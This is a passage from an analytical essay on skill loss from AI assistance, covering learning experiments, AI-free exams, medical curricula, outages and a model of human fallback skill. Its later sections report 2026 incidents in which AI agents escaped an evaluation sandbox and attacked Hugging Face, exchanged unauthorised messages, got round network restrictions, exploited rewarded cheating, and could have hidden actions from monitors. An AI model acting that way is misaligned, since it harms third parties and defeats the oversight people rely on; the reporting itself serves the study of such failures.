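The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu's team excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed most of the weakest people from the group without a chatbot but kept those who got their answers from the chatbot. This rule and an attention check removed about a quarter of the group without a chatbot, compared with 3 per cent of the group with one. The improved experiment screened everyone beforehand with a short unaided test, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

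The chatbot group had missed some practice, and may also have been less willing to try once the chatbot was taken away. They would not have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist. Someone taking an exam or treating a patient might behave differently. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

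A smaller experiment found weaker evidence of harm to skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 graduates logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle, two of the three groups could spend points to have a simulated AI place one object correctly, at a high price for one group and a low price for the other. Everyone improved between the first and last unaided tests. The group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the high-price group 1.66 and the low-price group 1.32. Even the widest of these gaps would arise by chance about one time in five. The groups were equally accurate in the last test, but the low-price group took 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for the group without AI.

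In the largest of these trials, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly 1,000 high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48 per cent better than the others during practice and 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI. The paper's own study, of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, similarly concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. This study is observational but, unlike any experiment, covers nearly three years of ordinary use.

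Earlier tools give some reason for caution about predicting skill loss from AI. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' problem-solving. But pupils using calculators still have to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can make that decision for them.

### Experts and novices

The results for beginners describe never-skilling, or at least slower learning, since most of the participants were still acquiring the skill. They provide little evidence about people who have already practised it for twenty years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) that included both junior and senior patent lawyers. Autor's team gave practising lawyers an AI for three months and then set them a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used the AI did better than lawyers who had not.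 Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor's team thinks that the AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

Novices do not always end up less skilled after using AI. In a study of call-centre workers, also reported by Yao, those who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. They may have remembered good replies that the assistant had shown them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who first learned colonoscopy with polyp-detection software later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and compared only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

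What novices learn depends partly on what they do while the AI is working. A call-centre worker who reads a suggested reply still has to deal with the customer. A trainee doctor still steers the camera and decides what the patch of bowel boxed by the AI is. But a student who copies the AI's solution to an equation doesn't practise any of the skills the exam will test.

Medical teachers also worry that learners will pick up something wrong from AI. Tsim and colleagues call this mis-skilling and cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. The misled students' confidence also no longer matched their accuracy. A test taken without AI would reveal such errors.

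### Hints instead of answers

In several of these studies, people who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who asked for answers. According to InfoQ, developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. In Liu's second fraction experiment, people who mostly wanted answers from the chatbot solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who wanted hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the chatbot.

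But participants chose how to use the AI, and the better learners may have used it differently. In Liu's data, the 37 people who had the chatbot but did not use it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the group without a chatbot. Not using a chatbot is unlikely to improve someone's fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start, although the short test beforehand had not clearly shown this.

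Two randomised experiments avoid this difficulty. Bastani's team gave another group of students a version of GPT-4 that offered hints, and that group did better in practice without doing worse in the exam. Such restrictions can discourage weaker students, and other students open an unrestricted chatbot in another window.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to discourage learners from asking an AI assistant for full answers while keeping those answers available. Its 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave guidance first and a full solution only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and improved scores on a later test without AI. The odds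 ratio for the test was 1.51, which would raise the score of someone who would otherwise get 60 per cent right to about 69 per cent. The other method, which gave 10 points for an answer reached alone or with general guidance and 1 point for an answer taken from the assistant, had no detectable effect.

The message worked on people who were practising to learn. An employee with a deadline may ask for the answer even though she knows she is learning nothing.

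### Contests and exams without AI

Competitive programmers can practise with AI but must compete without it at the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics, which prohibit AI from the qualifying rounds to the supervised finals. Yao linked entrants to their records on Codeforces, an open practice site where nobody stops people from using AI, and followed 10,419 of the site's users from 2018 to 2025.

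Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for traces it might leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Among users who never appeared in the two contests, those with stronger traces gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6 per cent of the average gain. Among contestants he found no clear difference. Newer contestants whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern belonged to higher-scoring teams at the AI-free collegiate contest, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

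Yao thinks the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to learn and exclude people who use it to avoid learning. That fits the experiments, but the traces are ambiguous, because programmers who are improving also solve more problems at the first attempt. The shift towards the pattern did not clearly follow the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Even if Yao is right, the contests mostly select people who already have the skill, and he doesn't show that they lead anyone to acquire it.

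Chess has had such a rule for longer. Players train with computers but compete without them. Yao cites a study in which training with computers raised ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly for weaker players.

A committee at MIT suggested a similar division for university courses in 2026. It was worried that teachers could no longer tell what students understood, and proposed allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment prohibits it. A supervised exam on paper is an easy way to enforce that ban. However, the students in Bastani's study also sat an exam without AI, and those who had been given unrestricted access still learned less. Maier and colleagues note that these students did not recognise the decline. A final exam can reveal such a loss only after the course is over, so short tests without AI during the term would probably do more for learning.

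Employers could use the same kind of unaided test when hiring, since a portfolio no longer shows what an applicant can do alone. But the test is only worthwhile for skills the job still requires. For a programmer, these would include finding faults in AI-written code, but probably not writing routine code from memory.

### What medical bodies recommend

Medicine has the most formal responses, and few of them require anyone to work without AI. Medical schools' policies range from outright bans to enthusiastic adoption, according to Tsim and colleagues. The Association of American Medical Colleges published seven guiding principles and a policy checklist in 2025. Dartmouth's medical school announced a four-year course on AI, and East Tennessee State University's medical school set up a five-step process for deciding on access to AI tools. These measures mainly concern how to use AI well and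 don't specify what students should be able to do without it.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy comes closer to protecting the unaided skill. Its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, recommends that doctors first become competent at standard procedures, that they avoid relying too heavily on AI, and that hospitals keep monitoring performance as they introduce AI. Hospitals do not have to follow these recommendations. Pedersen's team attributes the curriculum to unresolved questions about how doctors and AI work together.

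| Who | What they ask for | Binding? | Degree of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | No AI in qualifying rounds or finals | Yes, for entrants | Withdrawal for the contest |
| Medical schools with bans | No AI in the school's work | Yes, for students | Withdrawal |
| MIT committee | AI-free main assessment, free use otherwise | No | Withdrawal for the exam |
| European endoscopy society | Competence at standard procedures first, then monitoring | No | Protects teaching, restores nothing |
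| Association of American Medical Colleges | Principles and a checklist for using AI | No | None |

Most of these rules are meant to preserve skills rather than restore lost ones. None of the medical bodies seems to have tested whether its advice preserves unaided skill.

School-wide rules also don't control whether a trainee opens a chatbot at a given moment. In a survey cited by Tsim and colleagues, 85.5 per cent of doctors in postgraduate training already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1 per cent had received no formal instruction in AI. Tsim's team proposes that teachers designate some tasks as non-negotiable, to be done with a human expert and without AI. If hospitals adopted this, trainees would get regular practice.

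Doing some cases without AI may not be enough, though. The Polish centres were in effect already doing this, on randomly chosen dates, when their detection rate fell. If the software caused that fall, doctors need more than occasional unaided procedures, perhaps including feedback on how they did.

Feedback of that kind is hard to provide. Detection rates with the software on would hide any loss, so a hospital has to count unassisted procedures separately. It would need about 800 of them from before the software was introduced and 800 from after to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. A doctor who did 100 in each period would see a difference at least that large, up or down, about a third of the time even if her skill had not changed.

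## Whether the same triggers would arise with AI agents

The software in the colonoscopy studies marks a spot on a screen and leaves the rest to the doctor. An AI agent takes over much more of a job, because it can carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. At Google, AI generates about three quarters of new code, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it, according to figures from the company's chief executive cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). An engineer who spends the day approving code gets practice in reading it but may seldom write any.

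Companies that regret handing work to AI agents could decide to take some of it back. Jamming, a fatal crash and parents' pacts pushed other groups into similar decisions. Each of these triggers has a possible counterpart for AI agents, but most look weaker.

### When the service goes down

Satellite jamming gave merchant crews a reason to practise with paper charts because it lasted for months and affected every receiver on board. AI services also fail, but usually only for hours. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported problems within an hour and a half of each other and had fixed them by mid-morning California time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

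A second provider protects users best if services fail independently, but the September outage suggests that they do not. If three services were each down for 1 per cent of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. In September, SpaceX reported a failure at its Memphis data centre that affected xAI's Grok, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Some users guessed that people who had lost Grok and Claude then overloaded ChatGPT, although OpenAI blamed a routing error. Nobody has publicly established a common cause.

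In November a Microsoft failure disrupted services in 74 countries. *Business can't be usual as tech outages pinch, firms reassess risks* (Shinde, Das and Dutt, 2026) traces it to a hidden software defect that surfaced when traffic rose and server capacity fell. One in eleven users of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, switched to another AI tool during the outage, according to an analysis by the firm CultureAI in ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*. Of those who switched, 40 per cent used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data.

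The analysis doesn't show whether the other ten in eleven worked unaided, waited or did something else. Kerner (2026), in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, identifies the telephone as the fallback, and nobody had to relearn how to use it. The security specialists who spoke to ITPro mostly wanted companies to approve a few backup AI tools in advance, and none proposed practice without AI. After the September outage, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester recommended using several models and having "fallback workflows", which could include work by hand.

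A longer loss of access is possible if a provider cuts a customer off or a government imposes sanctions that last for years. OpenAI paused some uses of its most capable models for 11 days in September, though the pause seems to have affected mainly its own research. In each case, a customer could move to a rival or to an open model run on its own computers. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its mid-2026 research models soon. Moving to a slightly weaker model would disrupt a company much less than going back to manual work, so it would have to lose nearly every model at once before it needed people to work unaided. A long power cut could do that, but it would also shut down the computers those people would need.

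### Disasters and who investigates them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) cites a review by the research institute METR, according to which about 700 agents took part over six days. The incident was public and alarming, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot".

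The NTSB, which was independent of the airline, investigated the Buffalo crash and named a probable cause. AI does not yet seem to have an equivalent body. OpenAI (2026) investigated its own agents with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and arranged for the safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. These outside reviewers make the findings more credible, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

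An independent board might have reached a similar conclusion. The Buffalo investigation found that a pilot had responded wrongly, so better pilot training was a natural remedy. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded cheating, that its agents persisted with apparently impossible tasks, and that it had left its usual monitoring off during the evaluation. Its staff also made mistakes. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages, but the people who led the response in early July did not understand how serious this was. Better reporting would address that, and nobody found that staff had lost a skill.

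Many failures of AI agents will be harder to see than an air crash. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, each about its own incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A wrong figure in a report or a security flaw in a program is even harder to see, and may not be found until long after the agent has finished. Such errors might together cost more than an air crash, but no group of bereaved families would campaign over them.

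A slow decline can also prompt a reversal, as Sweden's return to schoolbooks shows, but only if someone measures it. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, suggests in IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* that more defects or security incidents can reveal that a developer is losing ability. That signal is unreliable when AI writes much of the code, because a better model could reduce the defects while the developer got worse. An employer would learn more by occasionally testing developers without AI.

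### What changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI responded to the July intrusion mainly with technical safeguards. It paused some training of its latest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also extended the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

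On 20 September an agent in training got round its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The operators Bainbridge described faced a similar problem, since they had to step in at short notice when an automatic system failed to act.

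OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents attack its strengthened defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood later reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

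The pause was a brief withdrawal, but OpenAI used it to repair the safeguards and has not described any effort to restore unaided human work. Its long-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, which would leave people less to do. There is good reason for this aim, since the agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take a person over 190 hours to read at ten seconds each. Still, the September delay suggests that staff should regularly practise stopping a run by hand. OpenAI has said it is clarifying who may stop one.

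By late November 2026, no other organisation appeared to have announced a return to human practice because of either incident, though some may have made changes privately. A few months is also a short time to judge by. The FAA issued its stall-training rule more than four years after the Buffalo crash, and airlines had over five more years to comply.

### Who answers for an agent's work

Responsibility can give someone the authority to insist on a skill, though it did not bring back the sextant or map reading by itself. The most obvious opportunity is in licensed professions, where a medical or engineering regulator could make candidates work without AI before they qualify, much as the Coast Guard's examination kept merchant academies teaching celestial navigation. A test at the start of a career would keep the skill in the curriculum, but would not ensure that people practice it later.

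A private user who has an agent write letters or plan holidays won't lose a licence if he forgets how to do these things himself. He suffers most of the harm, like a driver who can't read a map. Many programmers and office workers fall between private users and licensed professionals, because they answer to an employer but need no licence.

Addy Osmani, an engineer at Anthropic, argues in TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* that "a human has to take responsibility" however much AI helped. He advises people to practise their core skills and form their own ideas before asking AI, but he does not want programmers to give up agents. Frederici would have developers defend aloud why they accepted an AI's output. That should exercise their judgement, although explaining a solution takes less skill than finding one.

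Being held responsible for mistakes could also discourage people from practicing. A lawyer who drafts a contract without an agent may find a mistake harder to defend than if the agent everyone else uses had made it. Airline captains have a similar reason to leave the autopilot on. An employee who must approve hundreds of outputs a day may be formally responsible for all of them but have no time to examine any properly.

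### The cost of opting out alone

A student who quits TikTok on her own misses what her friends are doing there, but she isn't left out if they all agree to quit together. A programmer who gives up AI loses the work it did for her, even if her colleagues give it up too. In that respect AI resembles the map apps that students wanted to keep even if everyone else lost them.

Competition makes it harder for a company to give up AI for a day than for a person to give up a map app. If AI raises a team's daily output by a quarter, working without it for one day of a five-day week reduces the week's output by 4 per cent, from 6.25 days' worth of unaided work to 6. If AI raises output tenfold, the loss is 18 per cent. A company that does this alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. As AI improves, companies therefore have more reason to agree to do it together, but also more temptation to break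 the agreement.

Some employers have made it harder to opt out of AI by counting how much their staff use it. In May 2026, Amazon employees were reportedly using AI unnecessarily to raise their scores. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that Amazon told engineers, in guidelines published in October, that usage was not a goal and that a tool's failure to help was "a finding, not a failing". Amazon wanted less waste and better results, and still expected AI to be central to software engineering. But the guidelines may make it easier for engineers to work without AI on some tasks.

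Some programmers already say they avoid AI partly because they worry about losing skills. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of 30,903 developers, according to IT Brew, 59 per cent said they intentionally avoided AI at work or school, and 17 per cent gave the loss of job skills as a reason. "Avoid" could mean anything from skipping AI on one task to refusing it altogether.

Organised efforts are much smaller. *No Sloptober* (Onarheim, 2026) challenged people to go without AI tools for October, but participants made no binding commitment to each other. The website No AI Fridays, which is partly joking, asks software teams to give up AI assistants for one day a week. It lists one participant, the open-source project HTMX. *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*, Lubnina's column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that partners at Boston Consulting Group also recommend days without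 AI, and that Dropbox is considering memory exercises and puzzles. Puzzles may not help, because an employee who stops writing code needs practice at writing code.

### Teachers, time and the number of skills

Teachers are plentiful for now, because most experienced professionals learned their work before AI could do it. This will change as they leave. If 8 per cent of a profession left each year, regardless of age, half of those who had trained without AI would be gone in a little over eight years. Textbooks and old code would survive, and AI could help to teach, so few skills are likely to become as hard to recover as Fogbank. But some work may never have been done by hand. A company that builds a service around thousands of agents, for example, has no former staff who ran it manually.

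Cassidy Williams of GitHub points out that programmers can still open an editor and write code themselves, whereas an airline pilot needs a simulator or an aircraft to practice. Programmers mainly need time, and saving time was usually the reason they adopted the agent.

The number of skills may be the biggest obstacle. The Navy's course for ships' navigators included 26 hours on celestial navigation, a single skill. If a company wanted to preserve 40 skills, an employee who practised each for 26 hours a year would spend 1,040 hours, more than half a working year. The company would have to divide the skills among its staff or let most of the skills lapse.

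One way to choose which skills to keep is to ask what a business needs to survive an outage. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia calls this the "minimum viable company". Johnny Yu of IDC, another research firm, thinks AI still usually speeds up an application without being essential to it. If he is right, the list could be fairly short at present.

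### The human-fallback model

Singh and colleagues ask how much skill a profit-seeking firm would choose to preserve. Their model has two periods and a worker who is less productive than a working AI. Her skill, *s*, is the share of a standard workload she completes correctly alone. The AI's capability, α, is the share it completes when it works, and π is the chance that it fails and she must do the job herself.

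The firm chooses her engagement, *h*, which runs from 0, where the AI works alone, to 1, where she is fully involved. When the AI works, output is

α + δ*h*(*s* − α)

where δ is how strongly her involvement affects the result. If α is 0.9, *s* is 0.6 and δ is 0.5, full engagement cuts output from 0.9 to 0.75. The firm accepts this only because she may be more useful later.

Her skill grows when she is engaged and erodes when she is not. The model assumes that she learns best from an AI that mostly works but sometimes fails, because she needs both good examples and practice on her own. If γ is the rate of erosion and φ the rate of learning, her skill stays constant when

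*h* = γ / (γ + φπ)

As failures become rarer, π falls and the required engagement rises. The table uses γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5 from one of the paper's illustrations.

| Chance that the AI fails | Engagement needed to keep skill constant |
|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% |

With a very reliable AI, the worker would have to be involved in almost everything, and the firm would lose much of the benefit of automation. So a firm whose workers cannot leave engages them less as it expects the AI to become more reliable. With the paper's illustrative values, which are not estimates for any real firm, it would stop engaging anyone once it expected a failure rate below about 10 per cent. Failures in the model include cases the AI can't handle as well as outages, so they are more common than outages alone.

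Competition for workers can change the result. Singh and colleagues assume that firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so a firm attracts people partly by offering jobs in which they learn. The firm then has a reason to engage its more skilled workers, whereas a firm concerned only with a fallback engages the least skilled most. But if workers care little about learning, mobility reduces investment, because rivals can hire the people a firm has trained.

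The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that workers need real failures to learn. If they learned only by working with a functioning AI, the required engagement would be about 38 per cent at every level of reliability. Airlines avoid relying on real failures by creating them in simulators. Companies could do something similar with AI-free exercises. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI.

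The model leaves out two kinds of failure that matter for agents. When the AI fails, the firm loses only the work that the worker can't complete, so the model doesn't cover fatal accidents or stolen data. It also assumes that the firm knows when the AI has failed. An agent that produces a plausible wrong answer is more like a spoofed GPS receiver, and someone has to notice the error before any fallback can begin.

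### When a backup pays as AI improves

The expected benefit of a backup skill is the chance of a serious outage, multiplied by the loss the outage would cause and the share of that loss that skilled people would prevent. The skill is worth maintaining if this benefit exceeds the cost of keeping people trained. These quantities change slowly for satellite navigation, but for AI they may all change within a few years.

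Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance each year of a serious outage that would cost it $10 million, and its staff could avert 30 per cent of that loss. This human backup saves an expected $600,000 a year. Then suppose that each year outages become 20 per cent less likely, the potential loss grows by 30 per cent as the company hands over more work, and the share that staff can avert falls by 15 per cent.

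| | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious outage | 20% | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| Loss without a backup | $10.0 million | $16.9 million | $28.6 million |
| Share averted by skilled people | 30% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| Expected loss per year without a backup | $2.00 million | $2.16 million | $2.34 million |
| Expected saving per year from the backup | $600,000 | $469,000 | $366,000 |

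If the backup costs $400,000 a year, the company should keep it now and drop it by the fourth year, even though its expected losses from outages will have grown. If people could still prevent 30 per cent of those losses, the saving from the backup would rise to about $700,000. The decision depends mostly on whether people can still do a useful part of the work. A ship's officer still can, but an army brigade without satellites has already lost much of that ability.

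An hour of unaided practice would probably also mean giving up more output as AI improves. A company could respond by maintaining only the skills needed to stop its agents safely, protect its customers and run a few essential services.

Skills that help people catch agents' errors are more likely to be worth relearning than skills for outages, because people are much more likely to use them. An outage may happen once in several years, but an agent can make a mistake on any day. This benefit could also shrink if agents' mistakes become rare or too subtle for a person to find.

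### Gradual disempowerment

Some evidence supports the hope that people will learn from each serious failure where they have delegated too much, and will take some of the work back. The Buffalo crash led to a change in the law, and OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models in 2026.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that accidents might not reveal. It argues that people could lose influence over important social systems through small steps that each fit current incentives, without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. It also argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take research, regulation and international coordination.

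*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. The pauses of 2026 show that interruptions can happen. But the September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed with stronger safeguards and the same plan to develop more capable models.

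After an accident, organizations seem most likely to fix the faults it exposed. A company that has had a break-in improves its isolation and monitoring, and it may then feel safe enough to give agents more work. The earlier reversals give little reason to expect otherwise, since navies and airlines restored some manual skills but still left routine work to machines. An accident could lead to wider changes if investigators found that people had been unable to intervene because they no longer knew how to do the job. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 incidents led to such a finding.
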